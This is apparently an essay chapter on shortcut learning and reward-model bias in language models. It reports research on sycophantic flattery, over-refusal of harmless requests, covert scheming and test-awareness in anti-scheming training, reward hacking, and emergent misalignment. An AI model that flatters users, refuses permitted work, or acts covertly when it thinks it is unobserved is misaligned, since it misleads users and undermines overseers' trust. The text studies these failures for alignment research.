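"Approval means value" is a simple hypothesis, and it is often right. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If ChatGPT gives someone a broken spreadsheet formula, they will soon find out and disapprove. But someone who asks whether to quit their job tonight may well approve of a reply that encourages a rash decision. OpenAI also says that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. One possible interpretation is that simplicity bias favored a compact rule that worked on the older uses and failed on a new one.

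The problem with this explanation is that a thumbs-up records approval. A network that learns from the ratings what people approve of has learned what its labels measure, so approval isn't a shortcut in the sense used here. The fault would then lie in the labels, as it did with Hibbard's smiles.

The two explanations predict different reactions from users. If training had picked up a crude rule, such as "agreement earns a thumbs-up", users should often have disliked the replies that the rule favoured, whereas they should have liked the replies if training had tracked their approval accurately. Users in the A/B test did like the new version, which supports the explanation that the signal was bad. But these results are averages, so they don't settle the matter. Reward models can prefer flattery about as often as people do, but in the wrong cases.

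A simpler explanation is that OpenAI got the balance between its signals wrong. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the honest reply scores 1 point higher overall. If the weights are 0.5 each, the flattering reply scores half a point higher. A network would then have an incentive to flatter even if both signals were perfectly accurate about what they measure and the network had no preference for simple rules.

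On the published evidence, the episode is a poor example of simplicity bias in a network. If anyone equated approval with value, it was the people who chose the signals and their weights. OpenAI could test this further by asking users to rate the same replies immediately and again a month later. If the reward signal matched the first ratings but not the second, the labels were at fault. If it didn't match even the first ratings on flattering replies, the learner had oversimplified.

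It is also unclear whether the model had a proxy goal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, but users' reports establish only that the model flattered them. A model with a habit of agreeing would give much the same replies as one that sought approval. If a user said that they enjoy being contradicted, however, only the approval-seeking model would start to disagree with them.

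### Harmless requests with alarming words

Some assistants have refused to answer harmless questions like how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program. Researchers call this over-refusal. The obvious explanation is that the assistants learned to refuse requests containing words that sound dangerous, when their developers wanted them to refuse requests with dangerous intent.

| Request | "Refuse dangerous words" | "Refuse dangerous intent" |
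|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | Answer | Answer |
| How do I kill a person? | Refuse | Refuse |
| How do I kill a Python process? | Refuse | Answer |
| How do I get into my neighbour's flat without her noticing? | Answer | Refuse |

If the training data contain only requests like the first two, both rules fit them perfectly. The other two are distinguishing cases.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions of the third kind, including figures of speech, violence in video games, and definitions of alarming terms. The researchers made small edits to these to produce 200 harmful questions, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The harmful versions are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. Because the edits are small, the two versions have nearly the same length and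 grammar, so these can't explain why a model answers one and refuses the other. But small edits usually leave the alarming word in place, so the test provides little evidence about how models respond to harmful requests in innocent language.

Of the models Röttger and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused harmless questions most often. It fully refused 38% of them, including "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. The researchers attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to certain words, perhaps because words like "killing" had rarely appeared in a harmless sense in their safety training. They couldn't check this because the training data weren't public.

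Some of their own examples don't fit a pure word rule. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 refused to give advice on killing "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had processed the context but still refused. Asked about killing time at an airport, it objected to the literal meaning and then suggested ways to pass the time. Without the system prompt, the same network fully refused only 14% of the harmless questions, so the prompt clearly mattered, though the word rule may also have been part of the cause.

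### What training on a single word does

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides a controlled comparison, which observations of deployed assistants lack. It describes five versions of a model trained on the same 256 harmful requests. For each version, the researchers chose one keyword and added an explicit statement of refusal only to the responses to the roughly 51 requests that contained it. They then tested each version on 50 harmless requests containing its keyword. Every version answered fewer of these requests.

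This is good evidence that pairing a word with refusals in training can cause refusals of harmless requests. All the requests with the keyword were harmful, so "refuse when this word appears" and "refuse harmful requests with this word" fitted them equally well, and the models moved towards the shorter rule. But a single word is also easy for a network to detect, like the conspicuous features in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. This experiment doesn't show whether the models moved towards that rule because it was short or because the word was conspicuous.

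The cue can be a harmless phrase, so a list of dangerous words would miss this kind of shortcut. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies what is left of a harmful training request after the openly harmful words are removed. For example, "write a tutorial on building a bomb" would become "write a tutorial on building". In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to these leftovers than the harmless requests it answered.

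### Refusal rates in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests are larger or more detailed. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces 580 safe and unsafe prompts, with the words likely to cause a refusal marked, and a second set of longer conversations. According to the survey in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, with separate hard and toxic sets.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most of them released between 2023 and early 2025. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of the harmless prompts. Airavata, which refused the most harmless prompts, still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones, so even a small model can do much better than the word rule on this test.

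If models differed mainly in how strongly they followed the word rule, those that refused more harmless prompts should also have refused more harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such relationship, but *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a strong one (rank correlation 0.84) for different models and prompts. This is only weak support for the word rule, because a model that is cautious about everything would produce the same result. In the same tests, models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities, so the topic also matters considerably.

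For the newest Claude models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the following rates of refusal on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages.

| Model | No system prompt | On claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |

The system prompt raises the rate every time, as it did for Llama 2, but all the rates are low. A request can concern a sensitive subject without containing a misleading word, so these figures are weaker evidence about the word rule than matched pairs would be. They also exclude the effect of classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests in the finished product.

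Those classifiers can account for most of the refusals a user sees. On the hard part of OR-Bench, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, while the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of these refusals therefore did not come from what Opus 5 had learned.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

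A classifier may also block a request that it correctly rates as almost certainly harmless. Suppose that answering a dangerous request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and let $p$ be the probability that a request is dangerous. Blocking is the better choice whenever

$$1000\,p > 1 - p$$

which means whenever $p$ is above about 0.1%. A classifier with an excellent grasp of intent would therefore block a request that it considered 99.8% likely to be harmless. The user sees a refusal that looks stupid, but the system hasn't made a confident error, and its rule needn't be a simple one.

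*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first, because the model could have given substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. A less capable model answered the blocked questions instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the independent tester Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

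In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it on new data based on those rules. In the company's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to the other model. Anthropic says the new classifier allows more of the requests the old one blocked as a precaution, and is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones. Only the second change would suggest that the old classifier's rule was too crude. Anthropic could separate the two effects by setting both classifiers to catch the same share of dangerous requests and counting how many harmless ones each blocks.

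## Trials of remedies

Anthropic improved its biology classifier by changing its training data, and most attempts to fix a shortcut start there. New examples can increase the number of bits needed to encode a shortcut's mistakes, while a penalty can increase the number counted for the shortcut itself. Developers can also stop the learner from settling on a single rule, or give it the reasons for verdicts along with the verdicts.

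### Adding, reweighting and selecting examples

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the error. With preference data, someone first has to write the distinguishing cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features on which they had compared reward models with people. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to exaggerate it. The preferred response stayed the same, so each new jargon pair ranked a better, plain response above a worse one full of jargon. They then fine-tuned reward models on a mix of the new pairs and ordinary ones.

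On average, the reward models' rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had chosen responses with lists about as often as people did and flattering responses less often.

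The new pairs make overcorrection likely because the rule "avoid jargon" fits all of them and is as short as "prefer jargon", which fits none. Ruling out both would require some pairs in which the better response contains the jargon.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original pairs but changes each one's weight in training. Its program strips formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the preferred response and measures how much that response's lead over the rejected one changes. If removing bullet points cuts the lead from 2 points to 1.4, the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.4. A pair whose ranking reverses loses more weight, but no weight falls below 0.1.

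On the hard set of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, this remedy raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 41.3% to 50.0% and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.8% to 54.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model only reached chance.

When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5%, worse than with no reweighting. The timing mattered because a pair is risky only if the model currently relies on its surface features, and an untrained model doesn't yet rely on any particular features. Reweighting also can't help when the data contain no distinguishing cases.

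Both methods need someone to suspect a feature in advance. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's mistakes without this requirement. A language model trained to write good responses proposes likely next words, and REFORM picks those that lower the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good response with a low score. REFORM uses a second language model, trained on reversed preferences, to produce bad responses with high scores in the same way. It then keeps the responses that the reward model ranks wrongly and retrains the reward model on them with corrected rankings.

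Pathmanathan and Huang applied REFORM to 5% of the pairs in two safety datasets. They then padded, repeated, misspelt or capitalised parts of the test responses. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than the originals did, though they did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops could be due to chance.

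No person labelled the new responses in these experiments. REFORM treats a response as good because a model trained to write good responses produced it, even though the program steered that model towards responses with low scores. Some of those responses may deserve their low scores, and retraining on them would then introduce errors into the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model check a sample for this problem, and they suggest collecting human labels in practice.

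Simplicity bias can help find useful training examples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) worked with photographs of land birds and water birds, most of which had a matching background. They trained one network with extra weight on whatever it learned easily, so that it learned the backgrounds, and a second on what the first couldn't explain. They used the two networks to score the difficulty of each photograph's background and bird separately, and used these scores to choose a small training set. Ordinary training on the chosen 10% of the photographs did 11.33% better on the worst combination of bird and background than ordinary training on all of them.

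Their theory gives a condition for the background to dominate early training:

$$s\,(2\alpha - 1) > c$$

Here $s$ and $c$ are the strengths of the background and the bird as signals, and $\alpha$ is the share of photographs in which they match. The background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird if 95% match, but five times as strong if 60% match. The method depends on the network learning the shortcut first. But SGD learned handwritten digits before a faint extra pixel, and in such a case the first network would capture the intended feature instead.

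### Penalising known shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, make it costly for a reward model to follow any of several named features. Their method is called PRISM but has nothing to do with the PRISM collection of preferences. For each batch of responses, it adds to the training loss

$$\lambda \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \phi_j)^2$$

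where $r$ is the reward, $\phi_j$ is the $j$-th feature on the list and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another term demands a larger lead for the preferred response when the two responses have similar features, because the shortcuts can't then account for the choice.

The program measures length and vocabulary variety directly, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is an odd inclusion, since it is presumably much of what the annotators were judging. Even for length, zero correlation is the right target only if longer answers are no better on average.

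The PRISM model scored 87.8 on RewardBench, against 87.0 for the next best method in the comparison, and its rewards barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. But it scored 46.9% on RM-Bench's hard set, which is below chance, while one competing model scored 53.0%. The competing models on RM-Bench were also trained on different data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

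Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model without retraining it. They call this mechanistic reward shaping. To find the length direction, they average the model's internal activations on padded correct answers and subtract the average on concise ones. Scaling the difference to length one gives a direction $p$. For a new response with activations $h$, the edited model computes its score from

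$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component of $h$ along $p$. If $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and $p$ is $(1, 0)$, then $h'$ is $(0, 4)$.

The direction came from school mathematics but also worked on the varied responses in RewardBench 2. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the leading Skywork model, which had been giving padded correct answers lower scores, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy over the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count any drop within five points as no meaningful loss, but that threshold is generous because only about five points separate the benchmark's top five models.

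They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, which is closer to how developers use reward models. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% on average.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence from reward models, hoping the models would then prefer high-confidence labels only on questions they could answer. In one Skywork model, the correlation between the preferred label and being correct rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In the leading one, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, though removing half of the component left it unchanged. The method did not fix sycophancy, because edits that made the reward models agree less with users who were wrong also made them agree less with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

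### When removing one bias strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines how such fixes affect the biases they don't target. If a developer stops a reward model from favouring long answers, the language model trained on its scores may become overconfident, even though the reward model rewards confidence exactly as much as before.

A simplified case shows how. Let the features of the starting model's responses follow bell curves with covariances $\Sigma$, and let the reward be a weighted sum of the features with weights $c$. Training with the usual penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model then shifts the average features by

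$$\frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

If the developer removes a weight of 1 on feature $i$, the average of another feature $j$ changes by $-\Sigma_{ij}/\beta$. The side effect therefore depends on how the two features vary together in the starting model's responses.

This example uses $\beta = 1$ and a reward model that gives one point per standard deviation of length, confidence or quality. Longer answers tend to hedge more, so length and confidence have a covariance of −0.5. Longer answers are also slightly better, so length and quality have a covariance of 0.2. Confidence and quality are unrelated. The table shows each feature's average after training, in standard deviations from the starting model's average.

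| Feature | Reward favours length | Length removed from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Confidence doubles without the reward for length, which had been holding it down because longer answers contain more hedging. Quality falls because the reward for length had also favoured some better answers. In this model, confidence would rise by the same amount even if the reward model neither rewarded nor penalised it, whereas Lamparth and colleagues describe optimisation pressure as moving from one bias to another. Removing the reward for one feature is likely to have a large side effect on another when the two are strongly related in the starting model's responses and the penalty $\beta$ is small.

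If the relation is positive, removing one bias also weakens the other. Under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, this is still substitution as long as true quality doesn't improve, and their main proof uses such an example. That makes the term misleading, though the proof works just as well with a bias that gets stronger.

The theorem compares four starting models that differ only in how their features vary together. The reward model, the fix and the test responses are the same for all four. Training on the repaired scores improves two of the models and makes the other two worse. In each pair, one model also changes in a bias the fix didn't target. Every benchmark score is the same in all four cases, even if the benchmark uses the true quality of each response. A high score on RewardBench therefore can't establish that a fix will help once a language model trains on the repaired scores.

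To test the effect in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the leading Skywork model's scores minus a penalty for length. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and did four training runs with each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
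| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

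The trial is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points, perhaps because short answers leave less room to work things out. The penalty was also severe, since 8 points is a very large lead in the Bradley-Terry formula. A comparison with a model that writes equally short answers but is rewarded separately for justified hedging would help separate these explanations.

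Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, although the researchers had some reason to expect a change. They examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could favour them.

They also retested a published correction that estimates how rewards rise with length and subtracts the trend. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer models all ended up favouring shorter answers. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before. One model's choices on mathematics problems became 3.6 points less accurate. Mechanistic reward shaping did better,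 improving results for four of the five reward models on general prompts, though the two papers share several authors.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without disturbing another. They recommend testing each remedy by using the repaired scores to train at least two different starting models, or to choose among those models' answers. They also recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, though this covers only the listed biases.

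### Keeping several hypotheses

The remedies so far still train the learner to follow a single rule. An ensemble instead trains several reward models and combines their scores, for example by taking the lowest. If three models score a response 5, 5 and 1, the combined score is 1. But if all three have learned to reward length, they might each give a long, wrong answer a 5, and the combined score would be no lower than any single model's.

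In *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, because their members made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final training. Random seeds vary choices that are arbitrary for a learner, such as whether a maze agent detects yellow through the red or the green channel, but a strong preference for the simpler rule isn't arbitrary, so every member is likely to share it.

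Two methods from 2022 train models to differ from one another. *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, by Damien Teney and colleagues, trained a set of models and penalised them for responding to the same parts of the input. The inputs were collages of four images, each of which was enough to predict the label. Ordinary networks relied on one of the four, a handwritten digit, while some models in the set learned to use the other images. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn gave one network several outputs. All the outputs had to fit the labelled examples, but their predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting had to be as independent of one another as possible.

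Neither method identifies the rule that people intended. The models can differ in ways that don't matter, and the intended rule may not be among those they learned. But a label is informative where the models disagree, and Lee and colleagues used a small number of labels to choose among the outputs.

Suppose two rules survive training, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more accurate answer", and each predicts its favourite with 98% confidence. A developer can ask a person about one of these pairs:

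| Answer A | Answer B | Length rule | Accuracy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and right | Short and wrong | A | A |
| Short and wrong | Long and right | B | B |
| Short and right | Long and wrong | B | A |

Only the third pair distinguishes the two rules, so it is the one worth asking about. If the person picks A, the odds shift towards accuracy by the same factor of 49 as before. If the two rules start out equally likely, the answer provides an expected 0.86 bits of information, out of the 1 bit needed to determine which rule is right.

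A learner that strongly prefers the shorter rule would underestimate the value of asking. If it gives the length rule odds of 1,024 to 1, it expects the same question to yield only about 0.005 bits of information, because it can already predict the reply almost with certainty. Yet two replies in favour of accuracy would overturn those odds. The program that picks questions should therefore look for ones on which the rules disagree, without weighting the rules by their simplicity.

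Asking works only if the person can tell which answer is right, and both rules may be wrong. A question about behaviour also can't separate the explanations of Ana's biscuit-eating, because they make the same predictions about everything she will ever do or say.

### Acting cautiously when the reward is uncertain

Sometimes a machine has to act before it can ask. In *Inverse Reward Design*, published in 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a machine treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer wants. The designer wrote that function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence about those situations and poor evidence about others. If $\tilde r$ is the reward the designer wrote and $r$ is the true one, the machine assumes

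$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto e^{\,k\,V_r(\tilde r)}$$

where $V_r(\tilde r)$ is how much true reward a machine following $\tilde r$ would earn in the training environment, and $k$ measures how careful the designer was. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot whose designer thought about grass and dirt paths but forgot about lava. The training environment had no lava, so the written reward worked equally well there whether lava is harmless or disastrous, and the robot can't rule out either possibility. If crossing the lava earns 10 points when it is harmless and −90 when it isn't, while going round earns 7 either way, a robot that maximises its worst possible result goes round. In simulated worlds like this, the cautious robots avoided the lava much more than robots that took the written reward literally.

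The robot's caution depends on its prior beliefs. A reward function that has no term for lava is shorter than one that does, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions would make the robot nearly certain that lava doesn't matter. The robot also has to distinguish lava from dirt. If it treats everything unfamiliar as a possible disaster, it will also avoid new things that are harmless or valuable. In an assistant, this would be another form of over-refusal.

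### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

A reason can distinguish between two rules even when both give the same verdict. Suppose the parents had written "from Grandma" on one of the winter letters they kept. The verdict "keep" fits both the handwriting rule and the rule about what the family would be sorry to lose, but the note supports only the second. Training on reasons might therefore partly make up for the lack of examples where the rules disagree, which nobody thought to collect. But a model might learn to give the right reasons while still acting on a simpler rule.

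OpenAI put forward a version of this idea in its October 2026 post on the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company argued that more capable models will need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover, and said it is exploring ways to teach them why its principles matter. This is a research aim, not evidence of how models trained this way behave in unfamiliar cases.

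*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained models to reason from written principles against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. In 26 sets of tests unlike the training cases, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

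That is a large improvement on unfamiliar cases, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a shortcut, "behave well when this looks like a test". The result also doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. To measure that, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same cases and verdicts, give only one of them the reasons, and compare the copies on cases that look like ordinary use and in which a simple rule and the reasons lead to different verdicts.

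## Whether human values become a simple hypothesis for more capable models

Developers who write distinguishing cases or penalise shortcuts are trying to counter rules that are already simple for their learner. Which rules are simple may change as models improve, because a rule's description length depends on what the learner has already learned. A reward model usually starts out as a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. If that language model has already learned a concept of what people value, the preference pairs only have to identify that concept.

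### The case for optimism

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out this argument in 2020 in *Alignment By Default*. He compares values with trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but specifying which molecules make up a tree would take a long description. Neural networks that learn by prediction seem to represent trees more simply, often with a single unit or direction in their activations that responds to trees.

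Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the properties of an object that affect things far away from it. The positions of individual molecules in the bark don't affect anything far from the tree, so a predictor with limited capacity does best to ignore them. Many different learners should therefore arrive at the same concept. He thought "human" was a natural abstraction too, and that it included people's values roughly as "tree" includes a branching pattern. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

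If he is right, pretraining could do what an earlier example assumed, and cut the accuracy rule from 520 bits to 70.

### Which features fine-tuned language models use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, 2021) tested whether pretraining can make an intended rule easier to learn than the alternatives. They call a feature *extractable* if a pretrained model needs few bits to learn to detect it, and they measured this number from learning curves, much as Marty and colleagues later did.

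The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the intended feature was agreement between verb and subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. The researchers began with 2,000 sentences in which both features were present or both were absent. They then added sentences with only the shortcut and recorded what share of these each model needed to become nearly perfect.

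Across 20 such datasets, models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was the easier of the two, T5 relied on it even without any counterexamples. The hopeful argument depends on this result, because it means that ambiguous data can lead to the right rule if pretraining has made the intended feature easier to extract than the shortcut. But a much easier shortcut could stop BERT and T5 from using an intended feature, even though they could learn every intended feature in isolation. Lovering and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing a feature's extractability, so they haven't shown that extractability is the cause.

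*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews positively if the prompt had a certain feature and negatively if it didn't, and a second model scored the results. With the most extractable feature, GPT-2 needed no counterexamples to the shortcut. With three harder features, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts, in order of difficulty.

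Even then, GPT-2 often failed on prompts that had the intended feature without the shortcut, a combination that never occurred in training. It had learned not to rely on the shortcut, but had not learned what to use instead. GPT-2 is a small, old model, and Cruz and colleagues tested one shortcut at a time. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested newer training methods on more varied tasks in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, and found that stronger spurious correlations often, but not always, made models perform worse.

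All these features are much easier to define than fairness or kindness. Research on *emergent misalignment* comes closer to values. It studies how a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions too. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as a kind of shortcut learning, in which fine-tuning strengthens a broader factor that was already in the pretrained model and happened to correlate with the bad examples. If that factor were a single setting for good or bad conduct, the finding would be encouraging, because a few good examples might be enough to switch it to good.

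*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no such general setting. It measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from advice to code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

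They also compared the internal directions that separated misaligned answers from others. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (−0.04). If good conduct spreads the way bad conduct does, examples of it will mainly influence cases that the model already represents as similar.

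Pretraining seems to affect how widely a behaviour learned in fine-tuning generalises. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments on models that learned artificial tasks, with different amounts of a faulty behaviour in their pretraining data. Fine-tuning the models on a narrow version of the fault made it appear in other areas. The amount of the fault in pretraining hardly mattered for an easy task, but for a hard task, more of it made the fault spread further, relative to its strength in the area of fine-tuning. These experiments are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, though the tasks had nothing to do with human values.

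### A model of the raters may fit better

A concept can be easy to extract from a model without determining what the model does. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports a case where training models not to use a biased feature made the feature easier to extract. So even if a language model has a short description of human values, preference training might lead it to act on something else.

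Wentworth expected the main difficulty to be that ratings are only a proxy for what people value, so a learner can fit them better by modelling how the raters produce them, mistakes included. He hoped for a window in which the data are good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the learner to work out the raters' habits. He admitted that this window might not exist, and gave training a 10–20% chance of succeeding even if a simple representation of human values did exist. He put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

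The crossing formula shows why more knowledge could close the window. Suppose raters usually choose the more accurate answer but sometimes choose a flattering one. If model B knows much more than model A about how people respond to flattery, it needs fewer bits to describe which answers raters will choose.

| Rule | Labels it predicts correctly | Bits for model A | Bits for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
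| Prefer the longer answer | 90% | 20 | 20 |
| Prefer the more accurate answer | 98% | 70 | 70 |
| Prefer whatever raters will choose | 99% | 570 | 80 |

In this invented example, model A favours accuracy from about 150 comparisons to about 8,200, then switches to predicting the raters' judgments. Model B favours accuracy only from about 150 to 165. Pretraining made the accuracy rule short for both models, but for model B it made the rule about raters almost as short. The knowledge of people that makes values easy to describe could well make raters easy to describe too.

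*What Values May an AI Learn?* illustrates this point using honesty as an example. It considers a chatbot with a separate component, called a critic, that learns to predict a reply's reward from the chatbot's internal reasoning. The critic could learn to value honesty by checking whether the reply matches what the chatbot believes. It could instead learn to check whether the reply matches what the user believes. Both checks compare a text with a set of beliefs, so they are about equally complex, and the second predicts reward better whenever the user is mistaken.

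This critic learns from scratch, unlike today's reward models. According to the essay, starting from human text probably does a lot to make current language models behave well, but this effect will likely weaken as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

A 2026 post written at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, gives a broader argument for why good values generalise less well than ability. Training environments contain bugs, bad labels and strategies that their designers didn't foresee. Ability improves the score in almost any environment, even a faulty one, because a model that learns to exploit a bug is still learning something. But a model that cared about people as its designers intended would pass up some chances to score higher, so training would favour a model that took them.

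The post also claims that the world corrects errors of ability but not errors of value. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that the answer to a logarithm problem almost always begins with 2. When it uses a wrong answer to design a bridge, the simulated bridge fails, and the model can trace the mistake. But suppose training has taught a model to want both to be kind and to make people dependent on it. Nothing in physics or logic will reveal the second desire as a mistake. If the model examines its desires, it will judge them by the values it already has, so it might drop the wrong one or keep both.

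Of the three failures compared earlier, this argument describes the one caused by faulty labels rather than by simplicity bias. In the smiley-face and hospital-letter examples, two rules fitted the training data equally well and the learner chose the shorter one. In the Goodfire argument, the learner chooses the unwanted rule because it fits better, and that rule may well be the longer of the two. A learner with no preference for simplicity would choose it too. The mistake also appears in distribution, where raters reward it without noticing. In the post's account, simplicity bias helps ability but does little for values.

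The first claim is plausible, and the flattering version of GPT-4o is at least consistent with it. The second is true only by default, as the post acknowledges. A model that wanted to have the values its trainers intended could treat people's objections as evidence of error, but training would first have to give it that desire. The post reports no experiment, but researchers could test the contrast by giving a model one false belief and one unwanted preference, letting it work for a long time on tasks without human ratings, and measuring which fades.

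### Are values a natural category?

Yudkowsky has long disputed that an outside observer would find a short description of human values. In *Magical Categories*, he argued that people reject a tiny, realistic sculpture of a smiling face as an example of what they wanted because of everything else they care about. The boundary between what they accept and what they reject depends on their desires and not on any feature of the objects, so a learner without those desires has no particular reason to draw it there.

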